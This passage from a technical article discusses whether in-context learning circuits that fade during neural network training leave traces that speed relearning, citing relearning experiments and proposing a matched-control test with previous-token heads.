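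To measure relearning, Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning and trained each one on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45 percent of the network's choices at a given level, compared with 50 percent in the full grammar. They also trained the same architecture from random weights, and the table compares its learning times with the relearning times.

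| Level of the rules | Relearning while the representations survive | Relearning after they are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest to the tokens) | Slower | Slower |
| 2 and 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 4 (top of the tree) | Faster, by the largest factor | Faster |

A network can relearn slowly even when the structure is still there. Even at level 1, where the representations were intact at first, the fine-tuned network took longer to relearn the rules than a new network took to learn them. A new network learns these simple rules within very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned network first has to undo their suppression. At every level, relearning also took longer the later it started, and this increase began before the representations had deteriorated. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, which left more to undo.

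The results for levels 2 and 3 are better evidence that surviving structure speeds up relearning. By the end of fine-tuning, the network still knew the permitted half of the grammar but no longer had an advantage over a new network. General knowledge of the grammar is therefore unlikely to fully explain its earlier advantage. This conclusion is tentative because the suppression was also stronger by then and the relearning times come from a single random seed. A network trained from the start on only the permitted rules would be a better comparison.

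Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a transformer that they trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representation of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. When the researchers added French back to the training data before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but when they added it later, recovery was much slower. They saw similar results with English and Turkish, which have less grammar in common.

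Whether a vanished circuit can return may depend on how long ago it vanished. Training of the character network continued for millions of sequences after in-context learning (ICL) had faded. A checkpoint from soon after the fading might recover ICL faster than one from the end of the run, even if both score equally badly on the ICL test.

### Why fast relearning is not enough

Psychologists use the term savings for the effort that earlier learning saves when someone learns the same thing again. Palit and colleagues point out that early neural networks also showed savings, and cite work including Hinton and Plaut's *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). For a network, savings can be written as

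savings = 1 − (relearning time / original learning time)

If ICL took 10,000 steps to form and returns after 2,000, the savings are 80 percent.

Someone who relearns a forgotten list of words unusually quickly has probably kept some memory of it, because their general ability to learn lists has changed little. But a neural network starts with random weights and gains many useful features during training, so it may learn related tasks faster even if it has never seen them before.

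In the character network, the shared layer 2 would speed up the return of ICL even if nothing remained of the old previous-token heads. The network's features may also be better than they were early in training. For instance, if it represents different drawings of the same character more similarly, matching them will be easier.

The weights may also be close to a solution that uses the context even if the network never reached that solution, as the layer 2 weights were for part of the CIWL-only run.

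Comparing relearning with learning from random weights doesn't separate these advantages from any benefit of the old circuit. The invented numbers below show how misleading the comparison can be.

| Network before fine-tuning | Steps needed to reach good ICL |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10,000 |
| Fully trained, never had ICL | 2,500 |
| Fully trained, had ICL and lost it | 2,000 |

The network that lost in-context learning (ICL) needs 80 percent fewer steps than the one with random weights, but only 20 percent fewer than the trained network that never had ICL. Most of the reduction relative to random weights therefore comes from ordinary training, and only the remaining 500 steps of that reduction could be due to having had ICL before.

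### A test with a matched network

A better test would compare two networks with the same initial weights, data and amount of training. Both should end up using CIWL, but only one should ever have had ICL.

Researchers could make such a pair by training one network in the usual way and the other with its layer 1 heads blocked from attending to the previous token. The second network could not build the usual induction circuit, but it should still learn CIWL, which does not need previous-token attention. Researchers could then remove the restriction at the end of training and use this network as the control for the one that has lost ICL.

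The test would have four steps:

1. Check that both networks do well on the CIWL evaluator and perform near chance on the ICL evaluator.
2. Fine-tune both, with identical settings, on sequences whose labels change every time.
3. Record how many steps each needs to reach, for example, 90 percent on the ICL evaluator, and which layer 1 heads attend to the previous token.
4. Ablate those heads to confirm that the recovered behaviour depends on them.

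Researchers would need to repeat this experiment with several random seeds and start fine-tuning at different times after in-context learning had faded. If they only started late, they might miss a temporary trace.

Finding the same heads again would not be enough to show that the network retained the earlier circuit, because the initial weights may favour particular heads. The control starts from the same weights. If its in-context learning (ICL) also forms in those heads, their return in the other network is only weak evidence that it retained the circuit.

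| Speed of the network that lost ICL, compared with the control | Layer 1 heads that form the circuit | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | Its old heads, but different ones in the control | The old circuit left a usable trace |
| Faster | New heads | The ICL phase left something useful elsewhere, such as in layer 2 |
| About the same | The same heads in both networks | Initial weights and shared parts account for the return |
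| Slower | Any | Later training suppressed ICL more strongly, or made the network harder to change |

If the circuit returns faster in the old heads, the advantage could depend partly on layer 2, which had worked with a previous-token circuit in only one of the networks. Exchanging the two networks' layer 2 weights before fine-tuning would show how much of the advantage comes from that layer. A transplant alone could not replace the relearning test. Dahiya and Blondin copied a suppressing head into an early Pythia model, which showed what the head's weights could do there but not how easily training would produce them again.

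None of the studies described here includes this matched test. The closest is Singh and colleagues' experiment with borrowed layer 2 weights, but those weights came from networks trained on different data and stayed fixed while a new layer 1 was trained. The experiment therefore could not show whether the original layer 1 heads would return. The full test should take little compute, since the network has only two layers of eight heads.
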